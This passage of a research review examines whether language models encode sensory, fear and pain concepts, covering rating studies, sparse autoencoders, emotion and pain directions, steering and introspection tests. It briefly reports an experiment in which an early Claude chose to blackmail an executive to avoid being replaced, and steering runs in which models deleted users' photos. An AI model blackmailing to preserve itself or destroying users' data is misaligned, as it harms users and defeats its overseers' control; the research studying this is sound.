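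The danger direction in GloVe also has no effect on any behaviour, because GloVe only produces a table of vectors. Steering experiments need a language model, which uses its vectors to produce text.

BERT and ELMo, two early language models, compute a word's vector from its context, but this helped little in these tests. Grand and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.42 for BERT and 0.26 for ELMo, both below GloVe's 0.47. Chersoni and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over 1,000 sentences and found that BERT and ELMo captured much the same attributes as the older methods. They suggest that the real advantage of such models is distinguishing a word's meanings in different sentences, and averaging removes those distinctions.

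That advantage matters for hazards because danger often depends on the situation. Water puts out a burning curtain but makes burning oil erupt. A single vector for "water" has the same danger score in both cases.

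## Model ratings of words compared with human sensory ratings

Researchers can also give a language model the instructions that human raters received and compare its ratings with theirs, instead of fitting a function to the model's vectors. This works even for proprietary models whose internal states outsiders can't inspect, but it tests only what the model outputs.

### Agreement on single scales

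Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, collected ratings from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. According to the paper, GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini also learned from images. The models rated 4,442 words on the eleven sensory and action scales of the Lancaster norms. They also gave ratings on seven scales from the Glasgow norms, whose human ratings came from 829 people. The Glasgow scales cover properties such as how good or exciting something is, or how easy it is to imagine, without referring to any particular sense or body part.

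When the researchers asked ChatGPT how strongly it experienced a word through a sense, it replied that it had no biological body. They therefore changed the instructions written for human raters to ask how strongly human beings experience the word.

The correlations between the models' ratings and average human ratings were above 0.5 on most of the Glasgow scales and generally lower on the sensory and action scales, but the two ranges overlapped. GPT-4's correlation was 0.93 for how good or bad a thing is, 0.76 for touch and 0.64 for how exciting a thing is.

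People don't fully agree with each other either, so Xu and colleagues also used human agreement as a benchmark. They correlated the ratings from each model run with each person's ratings, then did the same for pairs of people. The table shows the gap between the two average correlations, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), for the three senses most relevant to fire and ammonia. A positive number means the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

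| Model | Touch | Smell | Sensations inside the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.25 | 2.26 | 1.84 |
| GPT-4 | −0.43 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| PaLM | 3.98 | 4.85 | 3.46 |
| Gemini | 3.84 | 4.22 | 4.06 |

Of these three senses, all four models did worst on smell, which is how people usually detect ammonia. GPT-4 came close to the human benchmark for smell and exceeded it for touch. A model can exceed the benchmark without knowing more about touch than people do, because one person's ratings include personal quirks, and a model whose answers stay close to the average can agree with most people better than they agree with one another.

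### Comparing whole patterns of similarity

Model and human ratings can agree on single scales but differ in how the scales combine. Xu and colleagues give the example of pasta and roses, which may both score highly for smell. People still consider pasta more like noodles than like roses because of how it looks and tastes. The researchers therefore used representational similarity analysis, which tests whether the same pairs of words are similar in both sets of ratings.

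Suppose a person and a model rate three words for touch and smell only. The person gives "ammonia" (1, 5), "smoke" (1, 4) and "ice" (5, 0), and the model gives them (0, 3), (1, 3) and (3, 1). The distance between two words u and v is

d(u, v) = √[(u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)²]

In the person's ratings, ammonia and smoke are 1.0 apart, smoke and ice are 5.7 apart, and ammonia and ice are 6.4 apart. In the model's ratings, the same distances are 1.0, 2.8 and 3.6. The order of the pairs from closest to farthest is the same, so the rank correlation between the two lists of distances is 1, even though the model rated ammonia and smoke lower for smell than the person did.

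For the actual comparison, the researchers made the scales comparable and used all six senses. Each person and model had to have rated at least 50 of the same words, which make 1,225 pairs. They then repeated the procedure with the action scales and the Glasgow scales.

For the two OpenAI models, the average correlation was about 0.4 for the Glasgow scales, slightly lower for the senses and about 0.2 for actions. For the two Google models, it was about 0.3 for the Glasgow scales and below 0.1 for both the senses and actions. The deficit for the senses relative to the Glasgow scales was tiny for OpenAI's models (d = −0.13) and very large for Google's (d = −2.46). The deficit for actions was large for both (d = −1.87 and d = −2.24).

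The claim in the paper's title, that models without grounding don't recover sensorimotor features, fits Google's models much better than OpenAI's. The much smaller sensory deficit in OpenAI's models is hard to explain if the main cause was a lack of sensory experience. General ability at the rating task probably made a large difference.

The result for actions is more consistent, but human disagreement may explain part of it. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, found that one person's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at about 0.64 for the senses and only 0.47 for actions. This lower agreement limits how closely a model can match human ratings of actions. Measured against human agreement, PaLM's shortfall was smaller for actions of the hand and arm (2.19) than for touch (3.98).

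Xu and colleagues suggest that models may do badly on actions because people seldom write about how they move, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. The first explanation is plausible for hazards. A recipe may warn that a pan handle is hot, but it probably won't describe how the arm and shoulder move when someone lets go.

### Whether training on images explains GPT-4's advantage

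GPT-4 matched human sensory ratings much more closely than GPT-3.5 did, and Xu and colleagues tested whether its training on images could be the reason. If it were, GPT-4 should have improved most on the scales most closely related to sight. To measure this relationship, they correlated human ratings on each of the 18 scales with human ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste.

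Closeness to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM. Ciaccio and Rinaldi take this as evidence that visual input adds to what language provides, and they propose similar comparisons with models trained on sound or smell.

However, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 may also differ in size, training text and fine-tuning, and OpenAI has not published enough detail to separate these causes. GPT-4's shortfall for taste was 0.05, down from 2.79 for GPT-3.5, the largest drop on any scale. Taste is also the scale least related to sight, so something other than pictures must have helped. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

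Results from newer models further weaken the case for training on images. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, touch, sound, emotion and time. On the five sensory scales, the ratings from Alibaba's text-only Qwen3 8B had an average correlation of 0.81 with human ratings, compared with 0.30 for Qwen3-VL 8B, a vision-language model of the same size. Meta's Llama 3.1, also text-only, scored −0.16 with 8 billion parameters and 0.73 with 70 billion. These models may also differ in their fine-tuning, but the results show that a model can give good sensory ratings without having been trained on images.

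Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest sensory score, 0.89, but scored only 0.19 on the movement scale, so the weakness on actions persisted. The best average correlation across all 14 scales was 0.76. Chlapanis and colleagues put the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach at 0.89 in their main text and 0.78 in an appendix, so the remaining gap could be 0.13 or only 0.02.

### Training a model on human ratings

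A low score can also mean that a model uses the rating scale differently from people. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 words. Each training example paired a question about one word on one scale, such as how strongly people experience "apple" by seeing, with the human rating as the correct answer. They then tested the model on 1,572 other words.

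The correlation between the model's and humans' patterns of similarities rose from 0.19 to 0.72. For touch alone, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The correlations for taste and smell rose least, with taste going from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues think this is because most words score below 1 on both scales, which leaves the model little variation to learn from.

They trained two other versions. One learned only from Dutch sensory ratings, but its similarity pattern for the English words still correlated at 0.58 with the human pattern. The other learned from multiple-choice questions about perception, and its ratings did not improve for smell, hearing or sensations inside the body.

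Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganised the model's representations. They found, for instance, that the original and fine-tuned models were most accurate on different words. But they compared only the models' ratings, which could change a great deal without a comparable change in the underlying representations.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. The model accepts images, so it almost certainly had information about which things people can see. It probably interpreted the question or used the scale in an unusual way, which fine-tuning then corrected. The fine-tuned model also did well on words it had not been trained to rate, so the original model presumably already had much of the information it needed. Fine-tuning closed most of the gap between the model's ratings and people's without giving it any contact with heat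 or odours, which suggests that the original gap was a poor measure of its sensory knowledge.

### Sensory ratings in context

The Lancaster raters saw each word on its own, so it isn't always clear which meaning they had in mind. Trott and Bergen collected ratings from 283 people for 112 ambiguous words, each in four short sentences. On one 0-to-5 scale, the rating for "jam" in a sentence about a traffic jam differed by 4.25 points from its rating in isolation. Raters associated "market" strongly with smell in "fish market", but rated it low on almost every scale in "stock market".

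In earlier work, Trott asked GPT-4 to rate the same sentences. Its ratings had correlations of 0.45 to 0.75 with the human ratings, with higher correlations for the senses than for actions. They also reproduced one of the main findings from the human data, that unrelated meanings of a word, such as the two meanings of "bat", differ more in their sensory associations than related ones, such as "lamb" the animal and "lamb" the meat. A model that adjusts its ratings to context could in principle treat "gas" differently in "gas leak" and "gas bill", which a single word vector can't do.

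Among people, a word's more familiar meanings tended to have stronger sensory associations. This relationship was much weaker in GPT-4's ratings (a coefficient of 0.08, compared with 0.28 for people), and it wasn't statistically significant on one of the two measures of sensory strength.

Trott and Bergen also tested how well distances between the vectors of 12 smaller language models predicted people's judgements of how related two uses of a word are. Adding the difference between the human sensory ratings of the two uses improved the predictions for every model. The distances therefore miss some sensory information that people use. The vectors could still contain it, since an overall distance mixes many properties together, as it does for the danger and size of animals.

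### What models list and what their features track

Rating scales specify which property a model should consider. Chlapanis and colleagues also gave models a freer task, listing four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "sympathy", a person might list a hug, friends, joy and the sun. The researchers sorted the answers into categories, such as things people can sense, feelings and mere associations, and compared how often each category came up for each noun.

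No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, although two groups of people would be expected to correlate at about 0.97. The models listed more associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models were no closer to people. In a second experiment, correlations for concrete nouns were somewhat higher, between 0.29 and 0.53. The human benchmark for these nouns was above 0.9, so models also described ordinary objects quite differently from people, although the paper treats the gap as specific to abstract concepts.

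The difference between listing and rating matters for safety advice. Someone who asks how to clean an oven won't ask how strongly people experience ammonia through smell, so the model would have to mention the fumes without being asked about them.

To see whether models hold such information internally, Chlapanis and colleagues examined two of Google's Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of simpler parts, called features. From a vector h, it calculates a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the vector as

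h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is a direction that the autoencoder has learned and b is a fixed vector. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt vector while keeping the number of active features small. As a result, many features respond to one recognisable kind of thing, such as family relationships. A researcher who fits a probe chooses the property in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, and researchers then have to work out what each one responds to.

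To find sensory features, the researchers started with 426 nouns that people had rated either very high on one kind of content, such as sensory or social, or as very abstract. Another model wrote ten sentences for each noun, each like a simple riddle ending in that noun. The researchers removed the noun, ran each sentence through Gemma and recorded which features were active just before the missing word. A feature became a candidate if it was typically active for at least five nouns of the same kind.

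They then checked whether the strengths of the candidate features followed the human ratings of the 751 nouns. For most kinds of content, the best features correlated with the human ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. Some features followed the human ratings more closely than the model's own answers did, so the model's ratings can understate the information it contains. Choosing the best of thousands of features inflates these correlations, but with 751 words, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce one above 0.2.

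It is less clear what these features respond to. One of the sensory features, with a correlation of 0.58, responded mainly to edible foods. Foods have strong tastes and smells, so a food feature would correlate fairly well with sensory ratings, but it would not show how the model represents a hot stove or ammonia.

The researchers also steered the smaller Gemma model by fixing one feature at a high value while the model listed properties. The sensory feature increased the number of sensory properties by 5.3%, and the social feature increased the number of social properties by 14.7%. These increases are causal evidence that the features affect what the model writes. However, a feature for food could also increase sensory properties by making the model mention more food. Chlapanis and colleagues treat steering only as a check on the features and don't claim that it makes the model's concepts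 more like people's. Google also trained these Gemma models on images, so the features may not have come from text alone.

### From a rating to a representation

Xu and colleagues asked models about human experience, but argue that a model still has to use its own internal representations to answer. They are right, though those representations could take almost any form. A model could rate "ammonia" highly for smell because it has a sensory-like arrangement of odours, or because it has stored the fact that ammonia has a pungent smell. People who can't feel pain gave normal ratings to verbal descriptions of painful situations, so even in humans a normal rating doesn't require having had the experience.

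The structural correspondence in these studies is also between model ratings and human ratings. A model could reproduce the human pattern of similarities by working out each rating separately when asked, without storing the words in that arrangement. To show that the correspondence holds for a model's internal states, researchers would have to compare distances between its internal vectors.

The models may also have seen the human ratings in training. The Lancaster norms have been public since about 2020, and large collections of web text could include them. Simple memorisation doesn't fit the results well, because a model that had memorised the norms should not have done so badly on smell and actions, and GPT-4o-mini should not have needed fine-tuning. Partial memorisation could still have raised some scores, but outsiders can't check this without the training data.

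Ratings of bodily sensation may also fail to reveal gaps in what a model knows about the body. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compared people's responses to 347 images with those of three models that accept images. The models linked beauty to much the same emotions as people did, but to different parts of the body. People felt more in the upper abdomen when they found an image beautiful, while many of the models' responses linked beauty to weaker sensations in the hands and feet. The images were unrelated to hazards, but the result suggests that a model could know that a word involves bodily sensation without knowing where people feel it. A warning about carbon monoxide needs this kind of detail because it has to mention the head and the stomach.

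None of these scales measures danger. The Glasgow norms come closest, because dangerous things tend to be unpleasant, exciting and hard to control, but events that pose no physical danger, such as a divorce, can be all three as well. The sensory scales don't distinguish heat from cold. Xu and colleagues also left out any rating that a model failed to give. These missing ratings were often for words that might break the model's content rules, and may have included some words for weapons, drugs or injuries.

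Carbon monoxide is an especially poor fit for sensory ratings, because accurate ratings for sight, smell and taste would all be close to zero. A model that encodes exactly how carbon monoxide kills could give the same ratings as one that encodes only that it is an invisible gas.

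## Danger and pain directions inside language models

Researchers with access to a model's internal vectors can study how it represents a hazard, which its ratings don't show. They can measure the model's state while it processes text about the hazard, then change that state and see whether the output changes. Several experiments from 2026 did this for fear and pain.

### Extracting a direction for fear

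In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 emotion words, such as "afraid", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, all about a character who feels that emotion.

The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded its vectors at each layer. They averaged the vectors within each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If mₑ is the average over the 1,200 stories for emotion e, and m is the average over all the emotions, the first version of the direction is

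vₑ = mₑ − m

Subtracting m removes what all the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. The result still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran emotionally neutral texts through the model and found the directions u₁, u₂, …, uₖ that accounted for half of the variation among their vectors. They then removed those components from each emotion direction:

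v̂ₑ = vₑ − Σᵢ (uᵢ · vₑ) uᵢ

The position of the model's current vector along the "afraid" direction measures how active that concept is. This is like placing word vectors on a danger scale, except that this vector depends on all the text the model has processed so far.

The "afraid" direction made words such as "panic" and "terror" more likely. It also activated on a message from a user whose phone was almost dead while someone was breaking into their apartment, although the message never mentioned fear.

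The arrangement of the directions also matched human ratings of emotions. Across 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the directions' main axis of variation correlated with pleasantness (0.81) and the second axis with intensity (0.66). This is evidence of a similar structure in the model's internal states, which comparing the model's ratings with people's can't provide. But it concerns emotions, not sensations such as heat, and Sofroniew and colleagues expected that much simpler word vectors might show a similar arrangement.

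### An overdose in a single number

To check that the directions respond to meaning, the researchers wrote messages in which only a number changed. In one, a user says how many milligrams of Tylenol they just took for back pain. Tylenol (paracetamol) can fatally damage the liver in large doses. The researchers measured the emotion directions just before the model's reply. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that "afraid" rose and "calm" fell as the dose reached life-threatening levels.

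No word in the message becomes more frightening as the dose increases, so the model has to combine the number with the unit and the drug's name. A second experiment shows where in the model this happens. The user says they feel great, took either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, have no pain left and want more. At the digit that differed, the early layers showed no systematic difference in emotion. In the late layers, the "terrified" direction was more active for 8,000 milligrams, especially just before the reply. The user sounds delighted in both versions, so the model wasn't just copying the user's mood.

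Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation, but it may also be preparation for a worried reply. In a separate set of conversations, activation along the emotion directions during the reply correlated more strongly with activation just before the reply (0.87) than with activation at the end of the user's message (0.59). On either interpretation, the model has evaluated the dose as harmful.

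The model made this evaluation without feeling the drug's effects, but a person might too. Someone who swallows 8,000 milligrams of paracetamol can feel well for hours and know about the danger only from the label, just as people know about carbon monoxide from warnings.

The direction also represents fear rather than toxicity. It responds to both a burglar and an overdose, so a high value doesn't identify the kind of threat. The model must have other information about paracetamol to tell a dangerous dose from a safe one. This could be a graded representation of harm or just a stored fact about the maximum safe dose, and the overdose test would give the same result in either case.

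### The same test on a text-trained model

Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts images, so training on pictures might have contributed to its response to the overdose. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the experiments with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's text-trained model, using the same number of stories (205,200). The stories again avoided naming the emotion, which makes it less likely that the directions simply represent the emotion words.

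Hong measured activation along four directions (afraid, happy, sad and calm) for each of six number templates. In 19 of the 24 combinations, activation rose or fell as he expected when the number increased. Activation along the "afraid" direction again rose with the dose of Tylenol. A model can therefore learn, from text alone, an internal state that tracks the stated dose of a drug.

In 20 combinations, the rank correlation with the number was above 0.7 or below −0.7, so at least one strong trend went the wrong way. Hong labels the measurements as cosine similarities, which compare the directions of two vectors and can't exceed 1, but his values reach about 2. They are probably projections that he did not adjust for the length of the model's vectors. If so, changes in length could have affected some of the trends.

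"Afraid" might rise with the dose because the number is larger, not because the danger is greater. The template about hours without food or drink has the same problem, since the danger also increases with the number. A clearer test would use a quantity that is safer when larger, such as a child's distance from a fire. If "afraid" fell as the distance increased, the size of the number alone couldn't explain the result.

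There is already some evidence against the simplest version of the size explanation. Larger doses raised the "afraid" direction but lowered the "calm" direction, so they didn't just raise every direction. In Claude, the digit 8 also had no consistent effect until the model combined it with the context. But the model could still be following a crude rule that more of a drug is worse, without representing the dose at which the drug becomes dangerous.

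The shape of the increase could help settle this. Doses of 500 and 1,000 milligrams are both ordinary for an adult, so a state that tracks danger should change little between them and rise much more at higher doses. Hong's rank correlation can't detect this pattern, because it equals 1 for any curve that always rises.

### Why steering is stronger evidence than a probe

Probes can pick up superficial differences. In another experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues fitted a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had, even when the speaker was hiding it. The probe was right between 39% and 83% of the time on dialogues it had not been fitted to, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they applied it to ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the dialogues.

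Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. At one or more layers, the researcher replaces the model's vector h with

h′ = h + c v

where v is the direction and c sets the strength and sign of the change. The model then carries on computing from h′. If its output changes in a way that fits the meaning of v, and random directions of the same length don't have the same effect, then the direction has a specific causal influence. A probe alone can't provide this evidence, because it only reads the vector.

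Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to test whether emotion directions affect which of two activities the model chooses. They calculated a preference score for each of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important (2,465 without steering) to defrauding elderly people (583 without steering). Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

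Anthropic also steered an early version of Claude with emotion directions in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Anthropic reported that Claude chose blackmail 22% of the time without steering, more often with the "desperate" direction and less often with "calm". These results show that emotion directions can affect important choices, but not that the "afraid" direction leads Claude to warn someone about an overdose. A model could write that warning using only its knowledge of paracetamol.

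The evidence from Llama is weaker. In Claude, directions that went with stronger preferences also raised preferences when the researchers added them. In Llama, the relationship was just as orderly but reversed, and only 3 of 35 emotions shifted preferences the expected way. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026), a blog post about the same work, suggests that positive emotions made Llama reject unsafe activities so strongly that the average score fell. That could be right, but the average changes were tiny. The "content" direction lowered scores by 4.6 points and "hostile" raised them by 0.7, while the averages for different categories of activity differed by up to 689. The reproduction is therefore much better evidence that a text-trained model has fear-related states than it is of what those states do.

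Steering also has limits. A large enough push can put a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce, and its behaviour in that state may not reflect how it normally uses the direction. Researchers can partly address this by also removing the direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Separating pain from fear and injury

Unlike fear, which concerns harm that might happen, pain usually accompanies harm that is already happening. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a separate pain direction in 25 models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They published their results in September 2026 and added more controls in October.

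They defined pain broadly. Half of the 200 sentences in their main set were about physical pain, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, or repeated failure or confusion. The other half were controls about fear, other negative emotions, bad events in the world, bodily sensations that don't hurt (such as sunlight on the skin), or neutral facts. The pain direction is the average vector for the painful sentences minus the average for the controls, with some control-related variation removed as in the emotion study.

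The researchers built one set of sentences from a rigid template and another in more natural language. They measured how well each direction separated painful sentences from controls by the probability that a random painful sentence scores higher than a random control, which would be 0.5 by guessing. In every model, this probability was at least 0.87 for the template set and at least 0.93 for the natural set. Results were similar for small and large models, and for models with and without fine-tuning.

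Those scores don't show that pain is unrelated to fear in these models, because the method subtracts whatever the two share. Suppose neutral sentences average (0, 0), fearful ones (4, 0) and painful ones (4, 2), where the first number reflects general unpleasantness. Relative to the neutral sentences, the fear direction is (4, 0) and the pain direction is (4, 2), with a cosine similarity of 0.89. Relative to the fearful sentences, the pain direction is (0, 2), and its cosine similarity to the fear direction is zero.

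The real results show the same effect. With the researchers' usual method, the pain direction from the natural sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. When they measured every direction relative to neutral sentences, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77. In these models, pain therefore shares much with other unpleasant states but also has a smaller component more specific to it.

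Tagliabue and colleagues also tested whether the direction represented injury instead of pain, using sentences about people who are injured but feel nothing. In every model, these sentences scored below the painful ones but above the other controls, so the researchers treat injury as a minor confound. The distinction matters for hazards because injuries such as frostbite can be severe without hurting, and a good concept of danger should still represent them as serious.

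Simple word vectors also separated painful sentences from controls fairly well, with scores of 0.84 to 0.88 for the natural set. However, the language model's readings along the pain direction were higher when a user insulted or mistreated the model than when the user was suffering, and the word vectors did not reproduce this pattern. The researchers took this as a sign that the direction is tied to the model's own situation.

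In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) compared the same insults and threats aimed at the model, at a user's coworker and at the user. Activation along the pain direction was highest for the model in some early and middle layers, but higher for a person than for the model in most later layers. He tested only 20 sentences for each target, but the results make it hard to treat the direction as a dedicated signal of harm to the model.

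The direction also responds poorly to bodily harm. Conversations in which a user described physical pain, such as a broken arm or a kidney stone, scored lowest of the 21 types tested, below even casual chat. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that physical pain may matter less in the models' training, or that a system without a body has less use for it. Their method may also lower the scores. Four of their five kinds of pain aren't physical, so whatever all five share is unlikely to be bodily. The method also subtracts the average of the controls, which include bodily sensations. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that models lack a detailed representation of physical pain.

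### What steering with the pain direction changed

Tagliabue and colleagues steered all 25 models while they completed neutral prompts ending with "I feel:", such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. With weak steering, the models wrote about being trapped or suffocating. With stronger steering, they wrote that they were worthless, unloved or a failure, and at the highest strengths most of them produced repetition or nonsense. The models almost never mentioned bodily sensations, even when steered with the direction from the template sentences, which had made words like "burning" and "excruciating" more likely when the researchers converted it directly into word probabilities.

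The researchers then had three Qwen 2.5 models choose between pairs of buttons. They first fine-tuned the models to stop denying that they had feelings, because the larger ones otherwise rarely engaged with the task. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the 32-billion-parameter model chose the harmful button.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
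| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0 | 13 | 3 | 59 | 75 |
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 83 |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1 | 15 | 15 | 36 | 88 |

The pain direction clearly affects these choices, and it has a much larger effect than the sadness or fear direction when the alternative is a harmless action. Ferrara found a similar difference between pain and sadness when he repeated the comparison with the lamp.

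A painful burn makes someone pull their hand away and be more careful next time, but steering with this direction made the model choose harm, including to itself. The steered model also pressed a button that promised to relieve its pain with no downside in only 56% of trials, compared with 86% without steering. When asked which button was better and which was worse, the steered model often named the harmful one both times, so its choices may not reflect a preference for harm.

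Tagliabue and colleagues compare this to the passivity of animals that can't escape pain, but they acknowledge that steering may instead overload the model's decision-making. Overload fits the narrow range of steering strengths at which the effect appears. At half the usual strength, most choices hardly changed, and at 1.5 times the usual strength, they depended on which button came first. Ferrara found large order effects even at the usual strength. He tested the 32-billion-parameter model without the extra fine-tuning, offering it a button that promised relief but deleted the user's files. The model chose that button in 67% of trials when it came first and in 9% when it came second.

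There is little evidence that models rely on this direction in ordinary conversations, though there is much clearer evidence that artificially steering it can change their behaviour. Without steering, the model never chose to delete users' photos in 560 trials in which they insulted or dismissed it. The researchers also removed the direction from all 25 models, and 24 of them responded to hostile conversations much as before. They caution that this result isn't very informative, because the models showed little distress to begin with.

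### Injected pain and what models report

In November 2026, Ferrara tested whether asking a model can reveal a change in its internal state, using Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. He added the pain direction while a model read and answered a neutral question. He then asked the model whether it had noticed a change and had it choose between pain, sadness, fear, something non-emotional and nothing.

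Steering can change the wording of the model's answer to the neutral question, so the model might correctly answer "pain" by rereading that text, without detecting its internal state. To control for this, Ferrara also gave the model the same altered text without the steering. Other controls included trials with no steering at all and trials with random directions, which he scaled to disrupt the output as much as the pain direction did.

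The three smaller configurations (Llama, and the smaller Qwen with and without the fine-tuning that discouraged denials) produced 52,920 reports. Ferrara tested 108 combinations of configuration, emotion, question wording and strength, with 120 trials each. In 106 of them, the model never named the right emotion with steering in a trial where it had failed to name it from the text alone. The larger Qwen model never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials.

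In those tests, Ferrara stopped steering before the model wrote its report. In later tests, he kept the direction active throughout. At about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used, at most 1.9% of models' reports named pain. At a higher strength, 37.8% of Llama's reports about itself named pain, but so did 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage that it treated as someone else's. Only the smaller Qwen model with the extra fine-tuning named pain more often in reports about itself than in this control, by 2.2 percentage points.

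The information was still present inside the models. A probe applied just before the report distinguished injected pain from injected sadness with at least 98% accuracy, compared with at most 77% when only the altered text was available. Ferrara could also train models to report the injected state correctly every time, but this skill didn't transfer well to new states. A Qwen model that had learned to report pain but not sadness called injected sadness "pain" in every trial.

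Ferrara's results apply to models with up to 32 billion parameters, and he notes that larger models might do better. Given these results, a model's description of itself is poor evidence about its concepts. A model may generate text denying that it has a representation of pain even when a probe can read one from its vectors. Similarly, a model's sensory ratings can understate the information in its internal features.

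### Representing pain without feeling it

None of these experiments shows that a model feels fear or pain. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble human emotions and depend on internal representations, and they say these don't imply subjective experience. They also found no sign that Claude has a lasting emotional state. The directions mostly follow the emotion relevant to the current passage, including that of a character in a story.

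Tagliabue and colleagues likewise say they have not shown that the pain direction involves conscious experience. They say steering might make a model play a character in pain. An author can write convincingly about a character's burned hand without feeling pain, and a model trained on such writing needs some representation of pain to continue the story. They also consider whether the direction might be a concept of the model's own pain, which would still differ from a state that functions as pain.

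Ferrara's experiments don't establish whether a model feels pain either. A model could feel pain without being able to report it. Even a correct report wouldn't prove that the model feels pain, since training it to attach the right label to a vector only requires it to distinguish that vector from others.

A text-trained model's pain direction comes entirely from writing, but it could still have some of the structure of felt pain. To find out, researchers could ask people to rate how much the injuries in descriptions of burns, cuts and bruises hurt, then compare those ratings with the model's internal states for the same descriptions. Comparing injuries that cause similar pain but different amounts of damage would help separate how the model represents pain from its knowledge of how serious an injury is.

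## Comparing text-trained models with models of images and sound

Researchers have compared language models with models that learned only from images or only from sound, to test whether their internal states are arranged similarly. Steering can't test this, although it can show that a direction for fear or pain affects a text-trained model's output.

### Measuring neighbour overlap

Because two models can give the same word quite different vectors, researchers compare the relations among the vectors instead. They choose items that exist in two forms, such as photographs with captions, and give the photographs to the image model and the captions to the language model. In each model, they then find the k other items whose vectors are most similar to a given item's vector. These are the item's nearest neighbours. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have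 in common:

alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ |Tᵢ ∩ Vᵢ| / k

Here n is the number of items, Tᵢ is the set of item i's neighbours in the language model, Vᵢ is the set of its neighbours in the image model, and |Tᵢ ∩ Vᵢ| is the number of items in both sets.

This invented example has five items and k = 1.

| Item | Nearest in the language model | Nearest in the image model |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | smoke | smoke |
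| Smoke | fire | fog |
| Fog | smoke | smoke |
| Ice | snow | snow |
| Snow | ice | ice |

The models agree on four of the five items, so the score is 0.8. Neighbours chosen at random would agree a quarter of the time, or k/(n − 1) in general. The models differ on smoke because people write about smoke and fire together, whereas a photograph of smoke looks more like one of fog.

The language model's neighbour for smoke is more useful to someone deciding whether to leave a building, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better concept of a hazard. A photograph of a kitchen full of carbon monoxide looks like a photograph of any other kitchen, and an image model would place it among them. A language model that placed the caption near gas leaks would score lower because it represented the danger.

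### Colour, direction and the convergence claim

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how language models' vectors for colour words are arranged with how the colours are arranged in human perception, and found a significant match. A code learned from text alone therefore need not be arbitrary by Barsalou's test of blue, green and red.

A year later, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a few examples could connect such an arrangement to a world outside ordinary text. For instance, they showed language models what "left" meant in a small grid written out in characters, then tested whether the models could use "right". Smaller models did poorly, but the largest, GPT-3, could handle some words the examples had not covered. The direction words apparently already had the right relations to each other, so examples of a few helped the model apply the others. If a model's temperature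 words were equally well arranged, a handful of thermometer readings might be enough to link "lukewarm", "hot" and "scalding" to actual temperatures.

Minyoung Huh and three colleagues made a much broader claim in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that as models grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared representation of reality, whether the data are text, images or something else. Their evidence included neighbour overlap, measured over the 10 nearest neighbours of each of 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision models.

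If the hypothesis is right, better language models should have a concept of fire closer to an image model's, even when they are trained only on text.

### Prompting a model to see or hear

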